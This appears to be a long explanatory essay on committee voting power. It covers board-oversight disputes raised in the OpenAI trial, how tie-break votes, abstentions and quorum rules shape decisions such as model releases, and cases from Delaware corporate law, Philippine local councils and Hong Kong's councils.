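According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises the same excerpt from Hagey's book, Altman told the directors that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. A director who believes that the specialists have approved something has little reason to put it on the agenda. Hagey's account relies on insiders, so it carries less weight than testimony under oath.

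The directors had a similar complaint about the release of ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that it was released "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness. But Toner had also said on a podcast two years before the trial that OpenAI announced ChatGPT in 2022 without warning its board.

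Tasha McCauley, another former director, said in her deposition that the nonprofit structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. She said the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, and listed resistance to oversight among their concerns. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Toner testified about Altman's "resistance" to oversight and his "manipulation" of board processes. Toner had been more specific in the podcast, saying that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions", which made it practically impossible to know how well they worked (quoted in Meyer, 2024, *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud*).

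Toner and McCauley both voted to dismiss Altman, so they have a reason to defend that decision. Murati now runs a competitor of OpenAI and supplied much of the material against Altman. But she also testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive, and she called her criticism "completely management related".

Even a complete record of the reviews would have been of limited use to the directors, because the review process was still rough. Lopatto (2026) reported Toner's testimony that the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. The directors also depended on Altman to tell them the results.

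Altman was a voting director at the time, so these events do not show what a person in a non-voting seat can do, although the methods themselves do not require a vote. The events also show that a vote can be of little use without information. The directors had the power to dismiss the chief executive, and used it, but one of them had to learn about a missed safety review from an employee.

### The replies and the verdict

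Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. When Molo asked whether he had misled people he did business with, Altman said he did not think so. He acknowledged "a breakdown of trust" with the board and disputed how Molo characterised other witnesses' evidence. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that, when Molo asked whether he always told the truth, Altman replied that there were surely times in his life when he had not. These answers concern his honesty in general and don't establish what he told Murati about the lawyers.

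In 2024, OpenAI responded that it was disappointed Toner kept returning to these issues, and cited an independent review that had concluded the board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or security. That finding concerns the board's motives. The directors could have received wrong information about safety reviews and still dismissed Altman because they no longer trusted him, which is roughly what they said at the time. At the trial, OpenAI also called Zico Kolter, who said that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, but he had joined the board only in August 2024.

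On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims of breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk said he would appeal. Because the claims failed on timing, the jury did not need to choose between Murati's account and Altman's. It also did not decide whether Altman misrepresented the lawyers' advice, whether Microsoft should have waited for the Deployment Safety Board, or whether the directors received false information.

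## Tie-break votes and abstentions in the count

A committee's voting rules can give influence to people who seldom vote. The chair may have the right to break ties, and a member who abstains may change the number of votes a motion needs.

### How often a tie-break vote decides

Suppose four members vote on whether to release a model, and the chair votes only if they tie. Each member is as likely to vote yes as no, whatever the others do. The four can vote in 16 equally likely ways, and six of these are ties. The chair therefore decides the result 37.5% of the time.

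If 2k members each vote yes or no independently with equal probability, the chance of a tie is C(2k,k)/2^(2k). C(2k,k) is the number of ways to choose which k members vote yes, and 2^(2k) is the number of ways the whole group can vote.

| Members besides the chair | Ways to tie | Chance of a tie at even odds | Chance if each votes yes 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 37.5% | 15.4% |
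| 6 | 20 of 64 | 31.3% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 252 of 1,024 | 24.6% | 2.6% |

In a committee of five, a chair who votes only to break ties is decisive exactly as often as an ordinary member. Either one can change the result only when the other four split two against two, which happens 37.5% of the time. The same is true for any even number of other members. Limiting a chair to tie-breaks therefore does not reduce the chair's power over a yes-or-no question, but it keeps the chair's opinion out of the record when there is no tie.

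A chair who has an ordinary vote as well as the tie-break is much stronger than one who has only the tie-break. If such a chair sits with three other members, the chair's side wins unless all three vote the other way. The chair is decisive 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. *The flip side of power* (Bolle and Otto, 2021) notes that researchers who measure voting power usually rate the chair as more powerful than ordinary members for this reason.

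If the number of other members is odd and they all vote, they cannot tie, so a chair who votes only to break ties never votes. An absence or abstention can leave an even number of votes, which makes a tie possible. Suppose there are five other members and each has a 10% chance of missing the vote. Exactly four will vote about 33% of the time, and the chair will break a tie about 12% of the time.

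This gives the chair a reason to care who turns up. Suppose the five would approve a release by three votes to two and the chair opposes it. If one of the three supporters abstains, or is away on the day the chair picks for the meeting, the vote is tied and the chair can defeat the motion without persuading any supporter to vote no.

Members of most committees read the same papers and often agree, so their votes tend to fall on the same side rather than split at even odds. The last column of the table shows how quickly ties then become rare. Two firm blocs of equal size, however, tie every time. Ties are very uncommon in large legislatures. *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?* (2013) counts 244 tie-breaking votes by US vice presidents in the Senate, about one a year since 1789. The British House of Commons tied 100–100 in December 2025 on a bill about a customs union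 with the European Union, its first tie since 2019, according to The London Economic's *Bill proposing new customs union with EU passes first stage in Commons*. Parallel Parliament's *UK-EU Customs Union (Duty to Negotiate) Bill 2024-26* (2025) lists it as the session's 386th vote. If around 400 members had voted at random each time, one would expect about eight ties by then.

### The chair's paradox

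With three options on one ballot, a tie-break vote can hurt the person who holds it. The voting theorist Robin Farquharson described this paradox in 1969, and Ana, Ben and Chloe's preferences produce it. Ana prefers release, then limited release, then delay. Ben prefers limited release, then delay, then release. Chloe prefers delay, then release, then limited release.

Suppose Ana is now the chair. All three vote at the same time, each for one option, and the option with the most votes wins. If each option gets one vote, Ana's choice wins. If everyone votes for their favourite, the vote is a three-way tie and Ana gets release.

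Ana has no reason to vote for anything but release, because her vote makes no difference if Ben and Chloe agree, and whatever she votes for wins if they don't. Ben and Chloe can predict this. Chloe will not vote for limited release, which she likes least, and has nothing to gain by voting for release, so she votes for delay. Ben now can't get limited release, because if he votes for it, Ana's tie-break produces release, his worst option. He therefore votes for delay, which wins by two votes to one even though Ana likes it least.

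Ana would do better if someone else had the tie-break. If Ben had it, the same reasoning would lead Chloe to join Ana in voting for release, which is Ana's favourite and Ben's worst option. If Chloe had it, the committee would choose limited release. In each case the person with the tie-break gets their worst result, because the other two have a reason to vote together.

In the laboratory, the other members mostly fail to combine against the chair. Granic and Wagner (2018), in *Where Power Resides in Committees*, put 96 participants at the University of Konstanz into committees of three with these preferences. Members earned, for example, €17, €12 or €7 depending on which option won, and each voted in four elections with different partners. In theory the chair's favourite should never have won, but it won 56% of the elections, and the chair's least favourite won 40%.

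The chair had an advantage mainly because one ordinary member often voted for the chair's favourite, against their own financial interest. This happened more often when the chair earned the position by doing well in a word-coding task than when the experimenters assigned it at random. Calling the person with the tie-break "the chair" made no difference. An earlier version of the study, *Tie-Breaking Power in Committees* (Wagner and Granic, 2017), attributed the chair's advantage largely to members' limited strategic sophistication.

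These participants could not talk to one another. On a real committee, Ben and Chloe could agree on delay beforehand, but Ana could also offer one of them something in return for a vote. The paradox also requires Ben and Chloe to know what Ana wants. Granic's *The Bayesian chair voting game* models members who are unsure of the chair's preferences, and the chair's favourite can then win even if everybody votes strategically. Laboratory committees behaved much as this theory predicted. A chief executive who chairs the board and keeps a preference private may therefore get more from a tie-break than one who announces it.

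The paradox disappears if the three members vote on two options at a time. Three votes on two options cannot tie, so Ana never gets to use her extra power.

### How a chair should break a tie

US vice presidents can break a tie however they like. Speakers in the Westminster tradition, who are supposed to be impartial, follow a convention that leaves them much less choice. The convention is named after John Evelyn Denison, Speaker of the British House of Commons from 1857 to 1872. In 1867 the House tied over a motion against restricting fellowships at Trinity College, Dublin, to members of the established church. Denison voted against the motion on the ground that any decision needed majority approval.

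Parliament of Australia's *The Speaker’s vote* gives three principles that have emerged from the Commons:

- The Speaker votes for further discussion where that is possible.
- Where no further discussion is possible, the Speaker votes so that no decision passes without a majority.
- On an amendment to a bill, the Speaker votes to leave the bill as it is.

The first principle explains why the Deputy Speaker voted for the customs union bill in December 2025. The bill was at its first stage, so a yes vote allowed further debate without making the bill law. Canadian Parliamentary Review describes the convention as a way of returning the question to the other members.

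People can easily mistake such a vote for support. In July 1974 the Speaker told the Commons that he and his deputy had not voted for the government the day before, although many people thought they had. They had voted against amending a bill, and would have done the same if the government had proposed the amendments. He said that to carry an amendment or a bill "there must be a substantive majority and not a casting vote", according to Hansard (1974), the official record of debates. Speakers have not always followed this convention. In Hansard (1976), an MP quotes Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure, as saying that their decisions "have not invariably been consistent".

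The convention stops the chair from using a tie to impose a personal preference, but it makes the outcome depend more on how the motion is worded. Suppose a release committee ties on a motion to release a model. A chair who follows the convention votes no, and the model stays unreleased. If the members hold the same opinions but the motion is to halt a release that will otherwise go ahead, the chair again votes no and the model is released.

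Voting for further discussion is not always neutral either, because the default outcome applies while the discussion goes on.

### What an abstention does to the total

A committee of nine votes on a motion to release a model. Four members vote for it, three vote against and two abstain. The result depends on whether the rules require a majority of the seven votes cast or of all nine members.

| A majority of | Result if the two abstain in the room | Result if the two leave before the vote |
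|---|---|---|
| Votes cast | Passes: 4 of 7 | Passes: 4 of 7 |
| Members present | Fails: 4 of 9 | Passes: 4 of 7 |
| All members | Fails: 4 of 9 | Fails: 4 of 9 |

Under the first rule, an abstention helps neither side. Under the second, the two abstaining members have defeated the motion, although they may have meant to stay out of the dispute, which they could have done by leaving. Under the third, even leaving has the same effect as voting no.

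In the Council of the European Union, an abstention does not block a decision that requires unanimity, but it has the same effect as a no vote when the Council decides by qualified majority. The Italian Senate counted abstentions as votes against until 2017, when it changed its rules to compare only yes votes with no votes.

An ex officio member who wants to stay neutral therefore needs to know the rule. A non-voting participant does not have this problem, because a count of voting members excludes them whether or not they are present.

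### Delaware's default for company boards

OpenAI Group PBC and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's default voting rules are relevant to their boards. Under section 141(b) of the state's *General Corporation Law*, a board acts by the vote of a majority of the directors present at a meeting with a quorum, which is a majority of the total number of directors. A company's certificate of incorporation or bylaws can require more votes or a larger quorum, and the bylaws can normally reduce the quorum to as little as one third.

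When a motion needs a majority of the directors present, a director who abstains has the same effect as one who votes no. Suppose four of a board's seven directors attend, just enough for a quorum. A motion then needs three votes, so if two directors vote for it and two abstain, it fails although nobody voted against it. A director who has a conflict of interest and stays in the room without voting has the same effect.

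California's default is similar for ordinary decisions, but not for all. Cal Corporate Law's *The Case of the Insufficient Majority* gives the example of a board with seven authorised directors, four of whom attend. Three of them can approve most actions, but they cannot set up a committee of the board, because that takes a majority of all seven. Unless the company's own rules required more, three directors could approve the release of a model but not create a committee to review it.

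Delaware uses the same voting rule for boards and their committees, but the quorum differs slightly. A board's quorum is based on all its seats, including vacant ones, while a committee's is a majority of the directors then serving on it. The Delaware courts applied the board rule in *Applied Energetics v. Farley*. Farley, the only director left on a three-seat board, had issued himself 25 million shares and set himself a salary of $150,000 a year. The court held that he could not validly do so alone. On a five-seat committee with two vacancies, two directors make a quorum. The company can lower the quorum to one third of those serving, so a single director could then act for the committee.

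Directors can also use the quorum to stop a decision they would lose. Suppose five of a board's nine directors attend a meeting, and three support a motion while two oppose it. If everyone stays, the motion passes by three votes to two. If the two opponents leave, the board has no quorum and cannot pass it. If all nine directors had attended, the two opponents would have made the motion easier to pass by leaving, because fewer directors would have been present and the board would still have had a quorum.

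The D.C. Code's *Quorum and voting*, which covers organisations in Washington, explicitly requires a quorum "when a vote is taken". An organisation can also write a rule to limit the effect of walkouts. Under Pacifica's *Article Six, Meetings of the Board of Directors, Section 5*, the directors who remain can continue if a motion gets at least as many votes as a majority of the quorum. In the example above, the quorum is five and a majority of it is three, so the three supporters could still pass the motion.

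A board observer cannot break a quorum by leaving or defeat a motion by abstaining. Zico Kolter, for example, attends OpenAI's company board as an observer rather than a director, so he does not count towards its quorum.

### When it helps to abstain

A member who knows less than the others may get a better decision by abstaining, even if that member has an opinion and voting takes no effort. The abstentions discussed so far looked more like weak or accidental no votes.

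*The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer 1995) begins with a puzzle from the 1994 Illinois elections. About 3.1 million people voted for governor, but only 2.1 million voted on a state constitutional amendment that came first on the same ballot. The people who skipped the amendment were already in the polling booth, so the effort of voting does not explain why they abstained.

Their explanation also applies to a small committee. Suppose three members want to release a model if it is safe and hold it back if it is not. One has studied the tests and knows whether the model is safe. The other two know only that it is 90% likely to be safe. The committee decides by a majority of votes cast and breaks ties with a coin toss.

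| What the two uninformed members do | Vote if the model is safe | Vote if it is unsafe | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vote for release | 3–0 for release | 2–1 for release | 10% |
| One votes for release, one abstains | 2–0 for release | 1–1, coin toss | 5% |
| Both abstain | 1–0 for release | 1–0 against release | 0% |

If the two uninformed members vote for release, they are right nine times out of ten, but in those nine cases the expert also votes for release and their votes change nothing. Their votes matter only when the expert votes no, which is when they are wrong. Feddersen and Pesendorfer call this the swing voter's curse. Their general result is that an uninformed voter who is indifferent between voting for either side does better to abstain. Fey and Kim (2000), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, reported an error in the published proof and supplied a correct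 one.

Abstaining is less attractive to uninformed members when some of their colleagues are partisans, who vote the same way whatever the evidence. If two partisans always vote for release, two uninformed members can cancel them out by voting against it, which leaves the decision to the members who know the answer. This may be sensible even if the uninformed members think the model is probably safe.

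*The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory* (Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey, 2005) tested both predictions with 56 Princeton students in groups of seven. The students had to guess which of two jars the experimenters had chosen. Each student looked at one ball from the jar, with a one in four chance of drawing a coloured ball that revealed the answer. They could then vote for either jar or abstain. Everyone in the group earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents if it was wrong. In some rounds a computer played the partisans by adding two or four votes for jar 1.

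Informed students cast 422 votes, all for the correct jar. When the two jars were equally likely, the uninformed students voted as follows.

| Computer's votes for jar 1 | Abstained | Voted for jar 2 | Predicted share voting for jar 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 8% | 0% |
| Two | 51% | 43% | 36% |
| Four | 19% | 77% | 76% |

The students came close to the theory's predictions, though nobody had explained the theory to them. They did less well when jar 1 was slightly more likely (five in nine). With no computer votes, they should still have abstained, but 20% voted for jar 1. With four computer votes, 58% voted for jar 2, the less likely jar, where the theory predicted 73%. Most had therefore understood that they should offset the computer votes.

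*Information Aggregation and Strategic Abstention in Large Laboratory Elections* found significant abstention and offsetting in larger groups too, but partisans harmed the groups' decisions considerably more than the theory predicted. This is a reason for caution on a release committee, where some of the best-informed people may be executives who want the release. An uninformed member who leaves the decision to them is relying on their motives as well as their knowledge.

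The students also could not share what they knew, whereas a committee member can ask the expert to explain the tests before the vote. And the case for abstaining is weaker in a small group because, as *Aggregating Information by Voting* points out, a voter in a small election can reasonably expect to be among the best informed.

Under Delaware's default counting rule, the two uninformed members cannot leave the decision to the expert by abstaining. If all three attend and only the expert votes for release, the motion fails with one vote out of three, even though the model is safe. If the other two leave the room, the committee has no quorum. To follow the expert's judgement, at least one of them has to find out what it is and vote the same way.

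## Philippine councils, where the presiding officer votes only in a tie

Philippine vice mayors and vice governors preside over their local councils but may vote only to break a tie. The Local Government Code of 1991 sets this rule for every municipality, city and province. The Code leaves most control of the agenda to each council's rules of procedure, which the voting members write and can change if they dislike the presiding officer.

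### Who sits and who votes

A municipal council usually has eight elected councillors and two ex officio members, the presidents of the local league of villages and the federation of youth councils. These two vote on everything, unlike the vice mayor, who also sits ex officio. City councils follow the same pattern, and provincial boards can have a third voting ex officio member, the president of the councillors' league.

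| Council | Elected councillors | Ex officio members who vote | Quorum, counting the presiding officer | Chance of a tie at even odds if all vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical municipality | 8 | 2 | 6 of 11 | 24.6% |
| La Carlota City, 2004 | 10 | 2 | 7 of 13 | 22.6% |
| Antique province, 2008 | 10 | 3 | 8 of 14 | None |
| Manila, 2025 | 36 | 2 | 20 of 39 | 12.9% |

Three ex officio members of the Oriental Mindoro provincial board complained of restrictions on their voting. In August 2025 the Department of the Interior and Local Government (DILG) replied that they could vote on all matters, including who sits on committees. Excluding them would reduce their role to "mere ceremonial participation", according to Mindoro Today's *DILG Upholds Voting Rights for Ex Officio Provincial Board Members*.

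Ex officio members can also abstain. SunStar's *How they killed Kons Mary Ann’s attempt to override Mayor Mike’s veto* reports that twelve Cebu City councillors, including the youth councils' representative, abstained on a motion to override the mayor's veto of an ordinance they had earlier supported. An override needs the votes of two thirds of all members, so the abstentions had the same effect as votes against it.

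### What a vice mayor controls without a vote

The Code gives the presiding officer fairly modest powers over meetings. As quoted in the Supreme Court of the Philippines' *La Carlota City v. Rojo* (2012), it requires the presiding officer to call the roll when someone questions the quorum, and allows a recess until enough members arrive. The council itself sets the dates of regular sessions.

Only the mayor or a majority of the members can call a special session. The council can then discuss only what the notice lists, unless two thirds of those present agree otherwise. A mayor, who has no seat on the council, can therefore choose the date and the agenda.

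Vice mayors also sign the payment orders for the council's spending and appoint most of its staff, according to the Municipality of San Enrique, Iloilo's *Duties and Functions*. The remaining details are in individual councils' rules. The City Government of San Juan's *Internal Rules and Procedures of the Sangguniang Panlungsod* divide control over a proposed measure as follows.

| Step | Who controls it |
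|---|---|
| Putting the measure on the agenda | Majority floor leader |
| Referring it to a committee | Vice mayor |
| Recommending or rejecting it | The committee, which has three members |
| Adding an urgent item during a session | Majority floor leader, with the consent of a majority |
| Keeping order and calling short recesses | Vice mayor |
| Signing the approved ordinance | Vice mayor, then the mayor, who can veto it |

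The majority party or coalition elects the floor leader, who chairs the rules committee and, under the rules, "shall control the Agenda". A majority of the council can force an item onto the next agenda by written request, but only if a committee has reported on it favourably. If the report is unfavourable, the council shelves the measure indefinitely.

The vice mayor's most useful power in San Juan is probably referring measures to committees. Two members of a three-member committee can stop a measure, so when two committees could plausibly take it, the vice mayor's choice between them may decide whether it advances. The rules limit this choice by requiring referral to the "corresponding" committee, and the sponsor can take the measure to another committee if the first fails to act in time.

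The vice mayor has some indirect influence through appointing the council's secretary, with the council's agreement. The secretary keeps the minutes, sends notices and must certify that a committee has held a hearing before the floor leader can schedule the next debate. Two of the three main Supreme Court cases on presiding officers began with disputes over who should be secretary.

### Ties when members are absent

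Some municipalities have an eleventh voting member, who represents indigenous peoples, so the vice mayor can break a tie only if somebody is absent or abstains. Absences bring the tie rates of councils with ten and eleven voting members closer together. If each member has a 10% chance of missing a session, votes will tie about 14% of the time in a council of ten and about 11% in a council of eleven.

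Abstentions can produce a tie in which the vice mayor's vote isn't enough to pass the measure. Ordinary measures need a majority of the members present. If eleven attend, one abstains and the rest split five to five, the vice mayor's vote in favor makes six of eleven, and the measure passes. If three of the eleven abstain and the rest split four to four, the vice mayor's vote makes only five, which is presumably not enough.

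### Voting to create a tie

In January 1968, the seven councillors of Naga City were about to choose a secretary and committee chairs. Four of them, from the Nacionalista Party, had a candidate for secretary. The vice mayor, Virginia Perez, announced that she would vote with the other three to create a four-to-four tie, and then vote again to break it. The four Nacionalistas went to court to stop her. In March they walked out of a session, and Perez and the remaining three changed the council's rules to allow her both votes.

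In *Perez v. De la Cruz* (1969), the Supreme Court of the Philippines held that the vice mayor could not vote twice. The law made her the presiding officer but not a member, so she had no ordinary vote with which to create a tie. The rule change was also void because the session had no quorum after the walkout. Some other vice mayors, including Quezon City's, did have an ordinary vote at the time because their city charters made them members.

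Cebu City had a similar dispute in 2017. Mongaya's *Not a tie maker*, a newspaper column that ridiculed the idea, reports that Vice Mayor Edgar Labella's group had lost its majority and wanted him to vote to create a tie. The majority bloc could have called the vote anyway but first asked the DILG for an opinion. *In determining simple majority* (2017) reports the department's reply that the presiding officer counts towards the quorum but not towards the majority, so the manoeuvre only delayed the majority bloc.

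### Counting the presiding officer towards the quorum

The distinction between quorum and majority comes from two later Supreme Court cases. In March 2004 Rex Rojo, a councillor in La Carlota City, resigned at a session attended by the vice mayor and six of the twelve councillors. The next day the vice mayor appointed him secretary of the council. The Constitution bars elected officials from such appointments during their tenure, so his appointment was valid only if his resignation was, and the resignation required a quorum.

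The justices upheld the appointment by ten votes to five. They counted the vice mayor as a member of the council, which meant that seven of its thirteen members were present, just enough for a quorum. Although he cast no vote, his attendance had therefore allowed a resignation to take effect, and with it the appointment of the secretary he had chosen.

In a separate opinion in *La Carlota City v. Rojo*, Justice Arturo Brion agreed with the result but would have counted the vice mayor for the quorum only. Suspending a councillor, for example, takes two thirds of all members, which is eight votes on a council of twelve but nine if the vice mayor counts as a thirteenth member. Counting a vice mayor who cannot vote on the matter would therefore make suspension harder. Justice Mariano del Castillo, dissenting, argued that someone whose presence rarely affects a vote should not count toward a quorum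 either.

The decision gives a vice mayor more power over attendance than the tie-break rule suggests. In a municipality with ten voting members, five can hold a session if the vice mayor joins them, and three of the five can then pass an ordinary resolution. If the vice mayor stays away, the five have no quorum, though they can send a colleague with police officers to arrest absent members and bring them in.

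### Seven votes to six in Antique

The second case arose after Vice Governor Rhodora Cadiao of Antique and a provincial board member left the majority party and joined its opponents. The new majority moved to reorganise the board's committees, and in February 2008, with all thirteen voting members present and Cadiao presiding, its resolution passed by seven votes to six. The resolution removed the floor leader from his post and some of his allies from their committee seats. The losing side argued that a majority was eight, because fourteen people had been present, including Cadiao.

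In *Javier v. Cadiao* (2016), the Supreme Court of the Philippines rejected this argument and held that seven of thirteen was enough. Under the losing side's rule, a vote of seven to six would have failed, and Cadiao could not have changed the result because there was no tie to break. The court also confirmed that ex officio members who represent a group may debate and vote like elected ones.

The justices reasoned that vice governors should be "the embodiment of impartiality" because they answer to the whole province, whereas other members speak for a district or a group. This reasoning fits provinces better than most municipalities, where the whole town elects the councillors too. Impartiality is also a standard that presiding officers may not meet, and Cadiao had recently changed sides.

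The dispute also concerned the agenda. The new majority had introduced the resolution as an "urgent matter". The board's rules required members to tell the presiding officer and floor leader before the session if they planned to do this, and such items needed two thirds of the members present. The trial court refused to apply the two-thirds requirement because it was not in the Code. The Supreme Court did not decide the point, and added that it could not strike down a legislative act solely for breaking internal rules. Members therefore have to enforce agenda rules mostly inside the council.

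### How majorities change the chair's powers

Until July 2026, proposed ordinances and resolutions in Cebu City needed the vice mayor's approval before they could reach the council's agenda. The council's majority then removed this requirement, along with the vice mayor's right to leave the chair and join a debate, according to *Council adopts new House rules, strips Tomas of key legislative powers* (Piquero, 2026). The majority floor leader was to handle legislative procedure instead.

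The vice mayor was Tomas Osmeña, whose allies had benefited from the DILG's opinion in 2017, when he was mayor. In 2026 his opponents relied on a 2025 DILG opinion that cited *Javier v. Cadiao* and concluded that presiding officers may not sponsor measures or take part in debate. SunStar's *House rules revision sparks debate as Council questions Osmeña’s role* (2026) reports that councillors received the new rules only that afternoon, so the majority had controlled the timing and information in a vote to reduce the chair's control over both.

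The law on this point is less settled than the majority suggested. Seares points out in *Councilor Andales uses 2019 DILG opinion* that the DILG had advised in 2019 that a vice mayor could sponsor an ordinance and temporarily hand over the chair to debate it. Neither opinion binds the courts, and the council asked the DILG for further clarification while applying the new rules.

Cebu's provincial board has been more openly partisan. According to Seares in *Vice Guv Soco and VM Osmeña cannot relinquish job of presiding officer*, the board barred an opposition vice governor from debate in 2019, and the same party lifted the ban for an ally in July 2025. A presiding officer elected by voters is hard to remove, but a hostile majority can take away most of the powers that the Code does not guarantee.

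### Cases where the presiding officer affected the result

There appears to be no published count of how often Philippine presiding officers break ties, or how often their rulings change a result. The evidence consists of individual disputes.

The clearest example of a tie-break is from Cebu in June 2005, when the provincial board split six to six on a symbolic resolution supporting President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo during a scandal over the 2004 election. Vice Governor Gregorio Sanchez broke the tie in its favor, according to *Cebu board expresses support for GMA* (2005). The article lists the resolution's sponsor among those who voted against it, so it may have mixed up the two sides or described a vote on a different motion.

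In December 2018 the same province's board voted eight to six, with three abstentions, to let Governor Hilario Davide sign a contract for a 20-storey building. SunStar's *9 votes needed for Davide to get authority* reported that the DILG's regional director said the measure needed nine votes. Vice Governor Agnes Magpale, who was presiding, then ruled that it had failed, although she and Davide were running together in the next election. Davide later withdrew the request, according to SunStar's *Davide, Magpale’s alliance strong*.

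Magpale followed official advice, so her own preferences probably mattered little. But a chair's ruling can be nearly final in practice. The losing side in Antique sued in 2008, and the Supreme Court did not rule until 2016, six years after everyone's term had ended.

Members can also overcome a chair's procedural move immediately. In February 2022, after months of delay, the board of Cagayan province was about to approve a budget of 4.5 billion pesos. The presiding vice governor, Melvin Vargas Jr., who was running for re-election alongside the governor's opponent, approved the floor leader's motion to adjourn. Two members blocked it, and the board passed the budget after a 30-minute recess (Visaya, 2022, *Cagayan board finally approves a budget of P4.5 billion for 2022*). The governor, who had no vote either, had ordered the special session. The province had been running on a re-enacted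 budget, so the delay had not shut the government down.

### The Commission on Appointments

The Philippine Commission on Appointments, a national body, uses the same voting rule. It confirms or rejects some of the president's appointments, including cabinet secretaries and senior military officers. Under the 1987 Constitution, the president of the Senate chairs the commission ex officio and votes only in a tie. The other members are twelve senators and twelve members of the House of Representatives. If each of these 24 members voted by a fair coin flip, they would tie 16.1% of the time.

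The Commission decides by a majority of all its members, which is thirteen whether or not the chair is counted. The chair's vote can therefore confirm an appointment only if all 24 other members vote and split evenly. If two are absent and the rest split eleven to eleven, the chair's vote brings the total in favor to only twelve.

The chair has more control over meetings than a vice mayor does. While Congress is in session, the Commission meets when the chair or a majority of all its members, thirteen, calls a meeting. A recess appointment by the president takes effect at once but lapses at the next adjournment of Congress unless the Commission has confirmed it. The Constitution requires the Commission to act within thirty session days, but a recess appointment can lapse without a vote if neither the chair nor thirteen members call a meeting.

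## Hong Kong councils, where officials control the agenda

In Cebu City, councillors who disliked their presiding officer rewrote the rules and took away most of his powers. Members of Hong Kong's councils are less able to do this, because much of the control over their agendas comes from laws they cannot change by themselves. The most important is *The Basic Law of the Hong Kong Special Administrative Region*, the territory's constitution since 1997, which China's National People's Congress enacted.

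The Chief Executive heads the government and takes advice from the Executive Council. The Legislative Council passes laws and budgets, and 18 District Councils deal with local matters.

### Advice to the Chief Executive

The Chief Executive presides over the Executive Council and appoints and removes its members. The Hong Kong government's *Executive Council* page lists 21 principal officials and 16 non-officials. The officials are not formally ex officio members, because the Chief Executive chooses them. But since 2002 Chief Executives have appointed every secretary who runs a government bureau, so in practice the seat comes with the office. The Basic Law, as reproduced in the legal database CYRILLA, also allows the Chief Executive to invite other people to sit in on meetings.

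Members give their advice individually, and the government presents the conclusions as collective decisions. The Basic Law doesn't require a vote. Under British rule, members usually talked until they reached a consensus, and if they could not, they sometimes took a straw vote. The governor then announced a decision.

Article 56 of the Basic Law requires the Chief Executive to consult the Executive Council before making important policy decisions, introducing bills, making subordinate legislation or dissolving the Legislative Council. Emergency measures and the appointment, removal and disciplining of officials are exempt. The Chief Executive presumably judges which other decisions are important enough to bring to the Executive Council.

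Article 56 also requires a Chief Executive who does not accept a majority opinion to put the specific reasons on record, but it does not require anyone to publish them. If members have not voted, somebody must judge what the majority thinks, most likely the Chief Executive as presiding officer.

In 2013 the government refused HKTV a free-to-air television licence. Leung Chun-ying, then Chief Executive, hinted that his advisers had not been unanimous, according to the South China Morning Post's *Leung Chun-ying denies overruling Exco over HKTV licence*. But he said that no Chief Executive had ever rejected a majority opinion and recorded the reasons, which would mean that nobody had used the safeguard in sixteen years. Most members may always have agreed with the Chief Executive, or Chief Executives may have dropped proposals that were going badly. Outsiders cannot tell, because the council's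 discussions are confidential.

The broadcasting regulator had recommended approving all three applicants, including HKTV. It said nobody had asked it to consider the government's new policy of issuing licences gradually, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former Executive Council members say advisory body is not a 'jury'*. The regulator had therefore advised on a different question from the one the government finally decided.

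### How the agenda decides who attends

Donald Tsang, who became Chief Executive in 2005, wanted non-official members to have more time to speak. In the Hong Kong government's *2005-06 Policy Address by Chief Executive (2)* (2005), he announced that only he and the three most senior officials would attend every meeting. Other officials could "opt to attend only when items on the agenda concern their portfolios". He also increased the number of non-officials from seven to fifteen.

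Non-officials are a minority of the council's members, but under this arrangement they can outnumber the officials at a meeting. Whoever decides which portfolios an item concerns can therefore influence who attends. Suppose ten of today's 16 non-officials oppose a proposal, while the other six and all the officials, not counting the Chief Executive, support it.

| Officials present | For | Against | Majority opinion |
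|---|---|---|---|
| The three most senior only | 9 | 10 | Against |
| Those three and one bureau secretary | 10 | 10 | None |
| Those three and three bureau secretaries | 12 | 10 | For |
| All 21 | 27 | 10 | For |

The Chief Executive would have to record reasons for going ahead only in the first case. This assumes that the majority means a majority of those present, which Article 56 does not specify. No public evidence shows that anyone has classified an item to change the balance, and a secretary usually has an obvious reason to attend when the item affects their bureau.

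### Ministers who propose laws but cannot vote

Hong Kong's ministers take part in the Legislative Council but cannot vote. Under the council's *Rules of Procedure*, designated officials may attend, speak for the government and put items on the agenda, but the rules on voting do not apply to them. The Chief Executive may also attend and propose bills and motions.

Members have less freedom to propose bills. Article 74 of the Basic Law bars them from introducing bills that relate to public expenditure, political structure or the operation of the government. They need the Chief Executive's written consent to introduce bills that relate to government policies. Few important bills fall outside these categories. In 2024 the council set up committees to study 26 government bills and one member's bill, according to the Hong Kong Yearbook's *Legislative Council*. Those numbers do not show how many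 bills members would have introduced without Article 74.

The members elect a President from among themselves. Under Article 72, the President decides the agenda and meeting times but must give priority to government bills. The President also rules on whether a member's bill falls within the limits of Article 74, and can therefore stop it before anyone debates it. A clerk prepares the agenda under the President's direction.

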